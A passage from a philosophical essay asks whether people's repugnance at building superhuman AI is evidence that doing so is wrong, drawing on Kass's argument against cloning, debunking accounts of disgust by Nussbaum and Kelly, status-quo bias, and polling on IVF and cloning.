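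Cloning involves flesh, whereas a superhuman AI would probably be software. The closest thing to a body in Boyd's account is the humanoid robot that walked beside Melania Trump at the White House, which many commentators found disquieting. A robot with little or no intelligence could have had the same effect. So if people feel repugnance at superhuman AI, it is unlikely to be disgust in the strict sense.

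The absence of kinship weakens the argument more, because Kass's best link between cloning and incest depended on kinship, and an AI is nobody's twin or daughter. The mother's cloned voice muddles a family role, but only slightly and with technology that already exists. An opponent of superhuman AI therefore needs another feature that such an AI shares with one of Kass's horrors, and none of these writers has found one as specific as kinship.

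Kass could also point to a specific act, since cloning requires someone to transfer a nucleus and a woman to carry the embryo to birth. One of Hoel's readers expected AI to advance differently, by exceeding human abilities one at a time wherever that was profitable. If so, the superior mind may emerge over a long run of product releases, each slightly better than the last. People would find it hard to recoil at the right moment because no single release would create that mind.

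De Vries found the same problem with Hoel's rule. A company has to build and test its AI to learn whether it passes the forbidden tests, and it might. "What then?" he asks. "Euthanise it? Keep it nevertheless?" He adds that nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and that the forbidden abilities may be tied to the ones the company wants. He cites the researcher Ryota Kanai, who argued that people can hold AIs to account only if the AIs can report on their own internal states, which is one of the main functions of consciousness. A law against hybrids is easier to write, because it can forbid the mixing before any creature exists.

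Finally, nobody had met a human clone in 1997, whereas general-purpose AI is already in daily use. ChatGPT and Claude are not "specialised in some fundamental way", so Hoel's rule would presumably have kept them off the market. Some people do recoil from such products. When a company advertised an AI companion necklace throughout the New York subway, riders defaced the posters with lines like "AI is not your friend". But Boyd expects such things to bother fewer and fewer people, and attributes this to habit. Habit may well be part of the explanation, but people have also learned what chatbots are like, and a reaction that fades because people have learned something relevant was probably mistaken.

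### Renunciation or delay

If strong AI is immoral in itself, nobody should ever build it, and no proof of safety would change that. This separates Hoel from people who only want more time. One of his readers proposed a pause on AI, "not forever, just for a few centuries", arguing that the benefits would still be available afterwards. But a delay would not make an act that is wrong in itself right. OpenAI's proposed limits, which loosen as safety methods improve, are even further from what Hoel wants.

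One can oppose AI without appealing to repugnance. In *AAAI*, Beckers starts from the worries that an AI might inflict extreme suffering on human beings and that human beings might inflict it on an AI. Someone persuaded by these worries might support the same ban as Hoel but, unlike Hoel, would have reason to lift it if they became certain that nobody would suffer.

The council does not call for renunciation. Boyd says some leading AI builders want to replace the human race with a superior intelligence. He rejects that ambition, but he wants people to find and build the kinds of AI that help. Kingsnorth renounces AI for himself, telling Audible that he will never use one, "at least consciously", and that he judges each new machine by whether it improves his life or makes it worse. That test is about effects, and another person could honestly decide it in AI's favour. In *Writers Against AI*,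 Kingsnorth takes a harder line. He opens with Marshall McLuhan's remark that only a "technological idiot" thinks that what counts is how people use a medium, which is much like Kass's complaint about experts who see every technique as a neutral tool.

People can start from similar feelings and reach quite different conclusions. Repugnance justifies a permanent ban only if it is correct and nothing could outweigh it. De Vries partly accepts the first condition. He agrees that we shouldn't create abominations, but thinks the benefits of AI are so large that they may justify accepting a few made by accident.

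De Vries also warns that if the more enlightened countries hold back, North Korea and other bad actors will build strong AI instead. Hoel was more hopeful about enforcement. In what appear to be his replies to readers, he argued that only very large companies could afford to train such systems, which would make them possible to regulate, and he pointed to the reduction of nuclear arsenals and the ban on biological weapons. But de Vries's warning is about whether a ban would work. If building a superhuman mind is wrong in itself, it is wrong for us even if someone else will do it, just as torture is wrong for us even though others torture.

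### What would be lost

The prospect of a permanent ban doesn't trouble Hoel, because he thinks humans could have nearly everything worth having without superhuman AI. They could settle other planets, live for centuries, and try out new political arrangements, and still recognise themselves in Shakespeare. He admits that this future would also contain racism and religious wars, and perhaps another holocaust. He prefers it anyway because he thinks humans are "the best it's going to get".

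Boyd gives a different reason for thinking the loss is small, though he does not draw Hoel's conclusion from it. Some things are worth doing for their own sake as well as for their results. Spending years on a problem makes a scientist patient and careful in a way that receiving the answer from a machine does not. If much of the value of science lies in the pursuit, a superhuman mind that made every discovery for us would give us less than it seems to. This argument is convincing for astronomy but much less so for cancer research, because patients care about the cure and very little about the character of whoever finds it.

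De Vries measures the harm of a ban by the lives that self-driving cars would save. About 1.35 million people died in road traffic in 2016, and he estimates that the cars would save at least 135,000 lives a year even if they prevented only a tenth of such deaths. But a self-driving car is specialised, and Hoel says that he distinguishes strong AI from weak. The figure counts against Hoel only if de Vries is right that nobody can develop weak AI without risking strong AI. The same is true of Boyd's example of Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student who uses AI to describe her surroundings and to make mathematics problems her screen reader can handle. She could keep using AI for both in a world that had renounced superhuman minds.

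The people with most to lose from renunciation are those who are ill now with something that only a much more capable AI could cure in time. Hoel may be right that human beings will eventually find such cures by themselves. The reader who wanted a pause of a few centuries saw the problem, and suggested that AI could start by helping our great-great-great-grandchildren. That is a lot to ask of people who are dying. It may still be right to ask it if creating such an AI is a grave enough wrong, but nobody can then say that renunciation would sacrifice little of worth.

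De Vries thinks a ban would also cause losses, because it would prevent perhaps billions of happy AIs from existing. This is his weakest objection, because beings who never exist do not miss anything, and many people doubt that we have a duty to create happy lives merely because we could. In another apparent reply, Hoel doubted that sentience was good in itself and wondered how much we would owe to a synthetic hive mind that cared nothing for its own members.

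### Whose revulsion is it?

In an essay for *The Free Press*, Kingsnorth declares that the internet and its consequences have been a disaster for the human race. He writes that he "won't try to prove anything" and that by now his readers either agree or they don't. Labaree complains that in *Against the Machine* Kingsnorth never considers whether some of his revulsion "might be his problem, not the world's". Labaree quotes a passage in which Kingsnorth, on holiday in a pleasant tourist village, suddenly sees everything around him, including the boats, burgers, cappuccinos, tea rooms and pirate adventure parks, as devoted to immediate gratification. Labaree comments that plenty of people feel like this on holiday without condemning their whole society.

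Kingsnorth's revulsion extends to AI, chain stores, vaccine passports and wind farms, and a reaction to so many things is weak evidence about any one of them. He would probably have recoiled from AI whether or not anything was wrong with it, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Kingsnorth also writes that he calls modernity the Machine, the book's central image, because a machine "is what it feels like", and Labaree answers that feeling like a machine doesn't make it one. Labaree himself feels revulsion at a subway carriage full of people staring at their phones, but it horrifies him because nobody planned it.

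Charles Carman, in The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, is more sympathetic. He finds some of Kingsnorth's grand claims too vague to call correct or incorrect, but compares him to Mrs Pengelley in Agatha Christie's story "The Cornish Mystery", who tells Hercule Poirot that she thinks someone is slowly poisoning her. Poirot waits until the next day to investigate, and by then she is dead. Carman argues that certainty about slow poisoning comes too late to be of use. This is a fair reason to investigate promptly. But Mrs Pengelley had noticed that she felt better when her husband was away, and Kingsnorth mostly fails to supply evidence of that sort. She was also wrong about who was poisoning her, although she was right about the poison.

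Other people feel wonder at the same prospect. *The Free Press* ran Kingsnorth's essay the day after one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued that AI will save the world. De Vries imagines AIs cleaning plastic from the oceans and crewing interstellar ships. Anyone who counts horror at superhuman minds as evidence that making them is wrong should also count this wonder as evidence that making them is worthwhile, unless they can explain the difference. They might say that wonder is a response to sheer power, and that people have felt it at the sight of atomic explosions. That is true, but horror can be a response to sheer power too.

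As a young man, Hoel found beauty in the vision of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who expected human minds to join into a single global brain and eventually fill the universe with consciousness. Now he calls it a horror. He attributes the change partly to studies of patients who behaved as though they had two streams of consciousness after surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of their brains. If cutting a connection can turn one mind into two, he reasons, then linking brains closely enough might turn many minds into one, which could amount to "the murder of billions". Someone who still finds Teilhard's vision beautiful can check that reasoning without sharing Hoel's horror.

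## The reply that disgust tracks prejudice

Many white Americans once felt about interracial marriage much as Kass feels about cloning. Clark and Fessler (2014), in *The role of disgust in norms*, point out that laws against such marriages were once the norm in the United States, that people defended these laws in the language of purity, and that even most American conservatives now approve of interracial marriage. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Some of those who disapproved in 1958 may only have worried about how the neighbours would treat the couple, but many felt repugnance. If repugnance is a way of perceiving wrongs, these people perceived a wrong that didn't exist.

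Kass's critics think he underestimates how often repugnance has been a form of prejudice, and they suggest why it goes wrong so easily.

### Contamination and the animal body

In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, a chapter of *Hiding from Humanity*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) poses a dilemma for Kass. People have felt disgust at Jews, at mixed-race couples and at the novels of James Joyce, and some still feel it when they see disabled people in public. If Kass says that disgust was a good guide in all these cases, his position is monstrous. If he says that it was a bad guide in any of them, he needs a test to tell wise repugnance from unwise, which McConnell and Kennett also found missing.

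Nussbaum also asks why anyone should expect disgust to be wise. Kass can't answer that we learn it from our culture, because he thinks the culture is corrupt and wants disgust to correct it. An evolutionary origin would not give it moral authority either. She concludes that he must think God or a benevolent design in nature gave it to us, and she objects that a state whose citizens disagree about religion can't base its laws on that belief. Her objection is a fair point about law, but it doesn't show that Kass is wrong about disgust.

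Her own account of disgust draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. In one, people sniffed two vials of the same smelly substance after hearing that one held cheese and the other faeces. Those who thought they were smelling cheese usually liked it, while those who thought they were smelling faeces found it repellent. So disgust depends heavily on what people believe a thing is and where it came from. It also differs from a sense of danger. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is gone, but they refuse a sterilized cockroach, and many won't even swallow one sealed in a capsule that would pass through them intact.

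According to Rozin, people who feel disgust are avoiding contamination, and the main contaminants come from animals or from our own bodies. Tears are an exception, perhaps because we think only humans shed them. Nussbaum adds that some animal traits, such as a cheetah's speed, don't disgust us. She thinks the things that do disgust us remind us that we are animals who will die and rot. Disgust then spreads by association, so people refuse chocolate fudge shaped like dog faeces even though they know it is fudge.

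Disgust also spreads to other people. Nussbaum argues that dominant groups attribute the sliminess, stench and decay that trouble them in their own bodies to groups they want to keep down, and so distance themselves from their own animality. German propaganda after the First World War portrayed Jews as soft, oozing parasites and praised the ideal German man in images of metal and machinery. On her account, Germans first wanted a group to look down on, then taught one another to find Jews disgusting. She thinks disgust at women and gay men has deeper roots, in men's anxieties about birth and bodily fluids, which would explain why it appears in so many societies. The Nation's *Back Talk* reports that in a later book she traced opposition to gay equality to the same fear of contamination and of the body's animal nature.

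Nussbaum trusts anger more than disgust because anger includes the thought that somebody has done wrong or caused harm, and other people can check whether that is true. With disgust, there is much less to check. You can try to persuade someone that bats are disgusting by describing the wet mouth and the rodent-like body, but if they still like bats, you have nothing more to say. Supporters of a Colorado ballot measure against gay rights seem to have understood this. They circulated pamphlets claiming that gay men ate faeces and drank blood, but in court they talked about "special rights" and dangers to society, and left it to the other side to bring up the pamphlets.

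The weakest part of her case is the theory that disgust is fundamentally about our being animals. Clark and Fessler reply that people often use animal imagery to mark out groups they look down on, but that this shows more about how cultures use disgust than about what disgust is. They may well be right. The historical argument doesn't depend on the theory, because propagandists can exploit disgust whatever it is fundamentally about.

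Her conclusion is also mainly about law. She argues that disgust is never a good reason to make a practice illegal, but someone could agree and still treat repugnance as some evidence that the practice is wrong. For example, a government might reasonably refuse to ban adultery just because people find it repugnant, even if they are right that it is wrong.

### An alarm for poisons and parasites

Daniel Kelly, another philosopher, attacks the evidence directly. His later essay *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology* summarizes the theory he set out in *Yuck!* (2011), which holds that human disgust combines two mechanisms. One evolved to protect the gut from poisons and other harmful food, and the other to protect the whole body from infectious diseases and parasites.

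This origin explains why disgust so often gives false alarms. An ancestor who refused good meat lost a meal, but one who ate bad meat might have died, so evolution favoured disgust that was triggered too easily. It also favoured disgust that people could adjust by watching those around them, so what disgusts people varies considerably between groups.

Kelly's second claim is that this flexibility allowed human groups to start using disgust to enforce their rules and to mark the boundary between members and outsiders. Disgust still produced the responses that suited its original function. Worrying about contamination is a sensible way to avoid cholera, but in social life the same worry makes people fear moral taint from a neighbour who has done them no harm. Kelly adds that disgust makes people less sensitive to what others intended and more willing to treat them as less than human.

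Kelly claims that disgust never justifies a moral judgement, not that every judgement accompanied by disgust is false. He imagines a woman who feels disgust at everything morally wrong and nothing else, and says that her judgements would still get their justification from whatever standard shows her disgust to be perfectly tuned. This seems to dismiss her disgust too quickly. A thermometer doesn't make a room warm, and we need an independent standard to calibrate it, but once calibrated, it gives excellent evidence of the temperature. If we knew that this woman's disgust was perfectly tuned, we should consult her about hard cases. Kelly's better point is that we have no reason to think anybody's disgust is tuned nearly so well.

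Disgust can be evidence that something is wrong even if it also produces false alarms. Suppose people recoil from 90% of the new technologies that are wrong and from 60% of those that are not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Someone who gave even odds that a technology was wrong should, on learning that people recoil from it, move to odds of three to two, or a probability of 60%, so the recoil is weak evidence. To show that repugnance is no evidence at all, a sceptic has to show that it is just as common where nothing is wrong.

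### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show this by finding a cause for the feeling that has no connection with its truth. Put together from Kelly's account and the likelihood ratio, the argument about some practice runs like this:

1. People's repugnance at the practice comes from disgust, which evolved to protect them from poisons and parasites, and which human groups later attached to their own rules and boundaries.
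2. Disgust responds to signs of contamination and to whatever rules people have absorbed, and neither depends on whether the practice is really wrong.
3. So people would be about as likely to feel repugnance if the practice were innocent as they would be if it were wrong.
4. So the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and their repugnance gives little or no support to the claim that the practice is wrong.

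Even if every step of this reply is correct, creating superhuman artificial minds may still be wrong. A man who suspects his neighbour of theft only because he dislikes the neighbour's accent has no evidence, but the neighbour could still be a thief.

Kelly's more general version says that if we can show that a psychological mechanism is "problematic" in a relevant way, and can identify the intuitions it influences, we should discount those intuitions as far as we can. He admits that he has no general definition of "problematic" and expects to judge each mechanism separately. One of his examples is the common belief that an object dropped from a moving plane will land directly below where it was released. The object keeps moving forward as it falls, so bombardiers have to learn to ignore this intuition.

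But nobody can observe moral truth the way a bombardier can see where a bomb lands, so anyone who says that disgust has misfired is relying on some other moral judgement, such as the judgement that interracial marriage is harmless. This isn't a serious problem for that example, because the case for interracial marriage is overwhelming and doesn't depend on whether anyone feels disgust. With a disputed technology, though, a sceptic can't simply dismiss people's disgust as another false alarm, because the dispute is partly about whether it is one.

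The second step is also weak because people absorb rules against cheating, cruelty and betrayal from their group too, and some groups adopted those rules for good reasons. Disgust attached to such a rule partly responds to whatever made the rule good. Fischer, in *Disgust as Heuristic*, argues that moral disgust signals that someone is breaking the norms that define our community, and that it is a good guide only if those norms are good. On this view, disgust at torture is a fairly reliable guide for citizens of a pluralistic democracy. Kass's disgust would also be reliable if his conservative ideals were sound, though Fischer doubts that they are. In both cases the reliability of the disgust depends on the rule behind it, so we have to argue about whether that rule is good.

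The first step needs evidence in each case, and the evidence is good for some prejudices. Clark and Fessler cite studies in which people more prone to disgust expressed more xenophobia and had more negative attitudes toward gay people and other stigmatized groups. This is roughly the evidence a debunker needs. If two people know the same facts about gay couples, and one condemns them more harshly because he is the sort of person who can't drink from a friend's glass, then his harsher condemnation is evidence about him rather than about gay couples.

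But a correlation can't establish that disgust causes hostility to homosexuality. Conservatives also tend to be more easily disgusted than liberals, so something like a strict upbringing might make people both squeamish and hostile. Experiments that induce disgust test the causal claim more directly. The correlation also doesn't show how many people with hostile attitudes got them from disgust rather than from scripture or their parents.

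### What the defenders of disgust can save

Clark and Fessler complain that critics of disgust choose their examples selectively. Disgust has supported racism and the persecution of gay people, but it also supports the condemnation of lying, unfairness, betrayal and hypocrisy. Liberals use it against smoking and eating meat. People now feel disgust at racism itself and at the laws against interracial marriage that disgust once helped maintain.

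This reply shows that disgust isn't tied to one political side, but it gives little support to the claim that disgust detects wrongs. If people felt disgust at interracial marriage when their neighbours disapproved of it, and at the ban when their neighbours disapproved of that, then their disgust followed their neighbours' opinions. People have also failed to feel disgust at practices that should have provoked it most, such as slavery, which, as Nussbaum observes, didn't seem wrong to most of the people who practised it.

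Repugnance would best support Kass's argument where it came before public condemnation, as Montaigne's horror at judicial torture did. Some people also felt repugnance at slavery when most of those around them took it for granted. A few such cases are stronger evidence than many in which people recoiled from what everyone already condemned. But we remember the cases that turned out well, including Montaigne's, and forget those in which one person's unshared revulsion was mistaken.

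Nussbaum rejects disgust even when its target deserves condemnation. She argues that someone angry at a racist can still want him to reform, whereas someone disgusted by him wants him out of sight. Her own anger at American politics tends to move her to protest, while her disgust at it leads her to daydream about moving to Finland. This is a sensible warning about what disgust makes people do, but it doesn't show that their disgust is inaccurate. Someone who recoils from a torturer may be right about the torture even if he is too quick to give up on the man.

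A second reply is that the argument would also count against every other moral emotion. The philosopher Alexandra Plakias accepts that disgust has led to terrible acts, but says the same objection would cast doubt on judgements based on guilt, anger, pride and even moral conviction. People have started wars in anger. Sympathy favours people close to us, so it can lead a judge to be lenient with a charming defendant and forget the victim.

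This reply succeeds against the argument from history. If a bad record were enough to discredit disgust, it would discredit anger too. Nussbaum answers, in Reason's *Discussing Disgust*, that particular cases of anger, fear or compassion can be misplaced, but that we should make law in response to the ones that stand up to scrutiny. Midgley would want to scrutinize disgust in the same way, by finding the thought inside it and judging that. Nussbaum is right that this is usually easier with anger, because an angry person can generally say who harmed whom. But this shows only a difference of degree between anger and disgust, and she wants a difference in kind.

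The reply is much weaker against Kelly, who objects to the particular things that trigger disgust. Sympathy responds to suffering, which matters on nearly every moral theory. Anger responds, if imperfectly, to how people treat each other. The smell of rotting meat, which triggers disgust, has no such connection with right and wrong. Kelly can therefore reject disgust and keep sympathy and anger, provided that disgust really does respond to something as irrelevant as a smell.

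Plakias and Kumar deny that disgust always tracks prejudice. Kumar claims that disgust fits cheating and exploitation because such conduct spreads. He adds, in *Foul Behavior*, that disgust also works as a signal, which helps people coordinate to punish the culprits.

If Kumar is right, the second step of the debunking argument is false for an important class of wrongs, because the disgust is a response to what makes them wrong. Extending this to AI would still be as hard as extending it to cloning. People who recoil from a company that lied about its safety tests might be having the reaction Kumar defends, but their disgust would be evidence about the lying and would not show that the company was wrong to build a mind.

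Plakias defends disgust differently. She thinks it usually follows a moral judgement and communicates that judgement to others. The person who feels it avoids the offending behaviour, the offender feels rejected, and bystanders learn not to copy what they saw. She argues that this is valuable because people readily imitate one another, as when seeing others litter makes someone more likely to litter. She therefore considers disgust fitting when somebody breaks a norm that the disgusted person endorses and the violation is likely to spread, especially if no law or punishment is holding it back. Her examples include cheating, racism and cloning. She includes cloning because the law hasn't caught up with it and attitudes toward it can spread even if the practice can't.

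Fischer doubts that contagion explains much. Taking office supplies home is contagious, and people disapprove of it, but it disgusts almost nobody. He thinks a brutal rape and murder is wrong because of what the killer did to the victim. We would condemn the killer just as strongly if we were certain that nobody would ever imitate him.

Letting the disgusted person's own norms decide whether disgust is fitting also creates a problem. Plakias says that disgust at gay people is unfitting because sexual orientation isn't contagious. But people probably do become more willing to marry across racial lines when they see others doing it. A segregationist who endorsed a norm against such marriages, in a state that had just legalized them, would seem to meet both of her conditions. She can reply, using a distinction she does draw, that a fitting emotion may still be a bad one to feel. But then calling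 his disgust fitting doesn't suggest that he was right about marriage.

In any event, her defence barely helps Kass. If disgust follows the judgement, citing it to support the judgement is circular, as Giubilini warned, and bystanders learn from it only what the disgusted person thinks. Clark and Fessler similarly think Kass is fundamentally mistaken to treat disgust as a sign of an objective moral fact, though they agree with him that people who can't feel repugnance are at a disadvantage, because they are worse at conveying disapproval.

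In *Being Appropriately Disgusted*, Besong rejects two of Kelly's claims: that disgust should carry no weight when we judge whether an act is wrong, and that we should not use disgust to motivate people morally. Plakias gives us good reason to doubt the second, but only the first matters to whether repugnance is evidence. Kumar's challenge to the first claim is stronger than Besong's.

### Recoil from artificial minds

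The debunking argument applies less well to superhuman AI than to interracial marriage, because people who recoil from software are unlikely to be feeling disgust in the strict sense. Kelly has therefore not shown that their reaction is unreliable. To do so, he would have to identify its actual cause and argue that this cause, too, has nothing to do with right and wrong.

Nussbaum's theory has even more trouble. In the German writing she describes, metal and machinery stand for everything that isn't disgusting. The novelist Ernst Jünger admired soldiers as "figures of steel", and she connects this kind of imagery with shame at being mortal and made of flesh. If she is right, a mind without a body ought to attract people who feel such shame. Her theory would then give at least as much reason to suspect enthusiasts who hope to merge with machines and escape their bodies as to suspect people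 repelled by the prospect. That suspicion could be mistaken, since someone may want to stop ageing simply because it is painful.

A sceptic could instead say that the cause is prejudice in favour of human beings. Some of the best evidence concerns art. *Defending Humankind* (2023), by Kobe Millet and colleagues, reports four experiments with 1,708 participants in total. People liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as made by AI rather than by a human. They also thought it less creative and felt less awe. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

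As in Rozin's experiment with the vials, the object stays the same while the description changes, and people's feelings follow the description. So the participants who preferred the supposedly human work can't have been responding only to what was on the canvas. Where a thing comes from can be a fair reason to value it differently, though the same preference would be prejudice if the labels had named a Black painter and a white one. A birthday poem means less to a woman who learns that her husband had a machine write it, and that reaction isn't unfair. People who see a painting partly as somebody's achievement likewise have a reason to care who made it, or whether anybody did. Liking a picture a little less is also very different from feeling repugnance at the existence of its maker.

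The recoil can be prejudice in the full sense only if artificial minds have moral standing, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. If some do, people might call a being that can suffer and make plans an abomination because engineers designed it and it has no parents. That would be alarmingly close to the cases Nussbaum describes, in which a dominant group looks for others to treat as less than fully human. The being's abilities wouldn't necessarily protect it, since Nussbaum thinks that Germans directed their disgust at Jews partly because Jews had been socially successful.

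Still, people can be repelled by the creation of such a being without being repelled by the being itself. Someone might object because its makers would own it, and then defend its rights once it existed. Such concern can be a pretence, as when opponents of interracial marriage said they were thinking of the children, but in some people it is sincere. One way to tell is to see how they treat the being after it is created. Someone who opposed its creation out of concern for it has good reason to be kind to it, whereas someone who finds it loathsome will probably want it kept out of sight.

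Suppose that artificial minds have no moral standing, because nothing that happens to them matters to them. Nussbaum's main objection would then not apply, since calling a machine an abomination would not wrong it and there would be no oppressed group for the disgust to degrade. Kelly's objection would still apply, because it doesn't depend on anyone being harmed. If repugnance at AI comes from a cause that has nothing to do with right and wrong, it is poor evidence even when it is harmless.

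Disgust at chatbots might harm people, because disgust spreads easily from a thing to whoever has touched it. People who find a chatbot repulsive may soon feel the same about a lonely man who talks to it every evening, and he has moral standing even if the chatbot has none.

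## The reply that unease is attachment to the way things are

A sceptic who can't attribute the recoil from superhuman minds to disgust can attribute it to novelty instead. Nobody has ever shared the world with something cleverer than human beings, and people often recoil from what they have never met. The recoil fades after they have lived with the new thing for some years. The thing hasn't become any less wrong, so the recoil must have been a response to its unfamiliarity.

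The attachment reply is easier to check than the argument from disgust, because opinion polls taken over a long enough period can show whether a recoil faded as people got used to its object, while nobody can watch disgust evolve. If novelty is the whole cause of the unease, we would be about as likely to feel it whether creating superhuman AI were wrong or innocent, since the AI would be equally new to us either way. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1.

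### Status-quo bias and the reversal test

A related explanation is status-quo bias, which means preferring a state of affairs simply because it already exists. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% wanted the better one. The two groups may have had different needs. To avoid this problem, researchers in another experiment asked people how they would invest an inheritance from a great-uncle. One of the investments became much more popular when the researchers said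 that a good part of the money was already in it.

If the same bias explains the recoil from superhuman AI, people who grew up with such an AI would be just as reluctant to give it up.

Bostrom and Ord devised a test for this bias to apply to proposals to make people more intelligent. When someone thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences, the test is to ask whether lowering it would have good ones. Anyone who rejects both changes should explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they favour it because it is the present level. So people who reject minds greater than ours should say whether they would welcome a world whose cleverest inhabitants were less clever than we are, and hardly anybody would.

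An opponent of superhuman AI can meet this challenge. Bostrom and Ord accept that a change may be too risky even if the present level isn't the best, and they concede that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes. Going from the best human mind to one far beyond it would be a very large change. They also consider only consequences and leave open whether some acts are wrong for other reasons. This matters most for the claim that creating a superhuman mind is wrong in itself. Someone who makes that claim doesn't have to show that the present level of intelligence is ideal, just as a man who refuses to steal a thousand pounds doesn't have to show that his bank balance is ideal.

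Hoel would pass a version of the test that asks about machines. He opposes raising AI's abilities and would also lower them, because his rule would exclude even today's chatbots. A critic might answer that Hoel prefers the status quo of ten years ago, but the Californian customers showed a different bias.

A friend put a similar reversal to Kass, asking him to suppose that human beings had always reproduced asexually and that inventors were now proposing sex, promising hardier and more varied children. Would Kass defend asexual reproduction because it was natural? He replied that the case is impossible, since only the lowest forms of life reproduce asexually and nothing like a human being could have arisen without sex. That reply avoids the question, but he also argued that sex enriches life, because a sexual animal has others to seek out and long for. If he is right, that is a reason to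 prefer sex whichever came first, which is the kind of reason needed to pass the reversal test.

### Two histories

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, is the usual example of a fear that faded. Critics of the early research predicted that it would lead to seriously deformed children. According to AARP, an American organization for older people, the preacher Jerry Falwell thought scientists were entering an area "far too sacred for human beings". The US government froze its funding for IVF research after a failed attempt at Columbia University in 1973. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. According to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, 82% of Americans now call IVF morally acceptable and 10% call it wrong.

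But it isn't clear that the general public ever shared the critics' fears. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports a poll from 4–7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth, in which 60% of Americans favoured IVF and 28% opposed it. Some 53% said they would use it themselves if they couldn't otherwise have a child. The pollsters asked people whether they opposed IVF as "not natural" or favoured it because it would give infertile couples a child, so the figures may not show what people would have said unprompted. Still, the Center for Genetics and Society has a point when it complains that commentators rewrite this history to argue that we will get used to cloning and "designer babies" too. Approval did grow later. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77%, already a large majority,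 in 1981 to 86% in 2001.

The poll from August 1978 counts against the novelty theory. IVF was then very new, and most Americans approved of it. They might have been more hostile a year earlier, when nobody knew how such a baby would turn out, but if so, a healthy baby changed their minds before they had time to get used to the technology.

Americans' opposition to human cloning, by contrast, has barely changed. In 1997, after the news of Dolly, 88% told a Gallup poll that cloning a human being would be morally wrong. In May 2026, 86% still said so, and only 9% called it morally acceptable. In the yearly series Gallup has kept since 2001, acceptance began at 7%, rose to 16% in 2018 and then fell. Kass was too pessimistic in thinking that jokes and films would soften this opposition, since it has lasted through almost three more decades of them.

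A defender of the novelty theory can reply that people have got used to the idea of human cloning but not to the practice, because nobody has yet produced a cloned child for them to see. People did see Louise Brown, the first child born through IVF, on magazine covers. The reply is fair, so the cloning polls can't refute the theory by themselves.

Cloned animals make a better test, because scientists have produced them throughout this period. In 2001, 31% of Americans thought cloning animals morally acceptable. The figure was 34% in 2025 and fell to 27% in 2026, the lowest yet. The latest drop may have little to do with cloning, since Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of birth control, gambling, teenage sex and having a baby outside marriage fell in the same year. But even without that drop, acceptance barely changed from 2001 to 2025. Most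 people have never knowingly seen a cloned animal, so they may have had little chance to get used to them.

The strongest evidence against the novelty theory comes from Australia, where people had come to accept IVF as a treatment for infertility. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* found that disapproval of using IVF to choose a child's sex stayed at around two thirds between 2007 and 2016, while the share who strongly disapproved rose from 31% to 40%. The laboratory procedure is much the same in both uses, and by then it was decades old. Australians who accept IVF for infertility but condemn it for sex selection are therefore responding to its purpose. They may be wrong about sex selection, but unfamiliarity with IVF can't explain their disapproval.

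### Learning or numbing

Kass denies that the "strangeness or novelty" of cloning explains our revulsion, and he has some support from the fact that disapproval has persisted in polls. That persistence doesn't establish his own explanation, because mistaken beliefs can be just as persistent, as when many Americans disapproved of interracial marriage for generations.

Kass has another answer for cases in which revulsion fades. He quotes Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who says that man gets used to everything, "the beast!" Kass thinks some repugnances deserved to survive and didn't, and he calls people who have forgotten how to shudder shallow. He thinks that by 1997 people had already grown used to IVF, surrogate pregnancy and embryo donation, which made it harder to see what was wrong with cloning.

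This exposes a gap in the sceptic's argument. The sceptic reasoned that because the feeling changed while the practice stayed the same, the feeling can't have been a response to anything wrong with the practice. But the same thing would happen if the feeling had been accurate and then worn off. A nurse who stops feeling faint at the sight of blood has lost a reaction that was no use to her or her patients. A prison guard can also stop minding when his colleagues beat people, though he was right to mind. The loss of a reaction is therefore not enough to show that it was mistaken.

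One way to tell whether people learned something or just grew numb as their unease faded is to check whether the harms they feared appeared. The ethicist LeRoy Walters ranked twelve concerns about IVF by how often they came up in the ethical literature, in the appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), prepared for the US government. Risks to the resulting child came first, and the unnaturalness of the method came ninth. The most common worry could therefore be tested against the health of children born through IVF, and as more healthy children were born, people who stopped worrying had learned something.

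The moral status of the early embryo came second on Walters's list. The birth of healthy children doesn't answer that concern, because IVF commonly involves disposing of unused embryos. In the Gallup poll that found 82% approval of IVF, Americans were still split over destroying frozen embryos left over from the treatment, with 49% thinking it acceptable and 43% thinking it wrong. Many people therefore accept the treatment but object to the part of it that critics described correctly. If they had merely gone numb, we might expect them to have stopped minding the destruction of embryos too. Views about abortion probably account for much of the objection, but the pattern still looks more like people learned about IVF than that they became numb to it.

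Numbing is also the more likely explanation if the people who benefit from a practice lose their unease while the people it harms keep theirs, as happened when slave owners got used to slavery more easily than slaves did.

Kass would warn against declaring a practice harmless too soon. He says we sometimes discover that a precedent was bad only when its logic leads us somewhere we never meant to go. This can happen, and he thought the acceptance of IVF was already helping people argue for cloning. But someone who relies on this reply has to say where the precedent will lead and roughly when. Otherwise, no record of good results could count against the reply.

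A good record is less direct evidence against the claim that a practice is wrong in itself, but it is still relevant. Kass thinks that designing a child sets the maker above the child, and an inequality that deep should affect how such parents treat their children or how the children feel about their parents. If careful observers found no such effect after several decades, Kass could still insist that the inequality existed, but others would have less reason to believe him.

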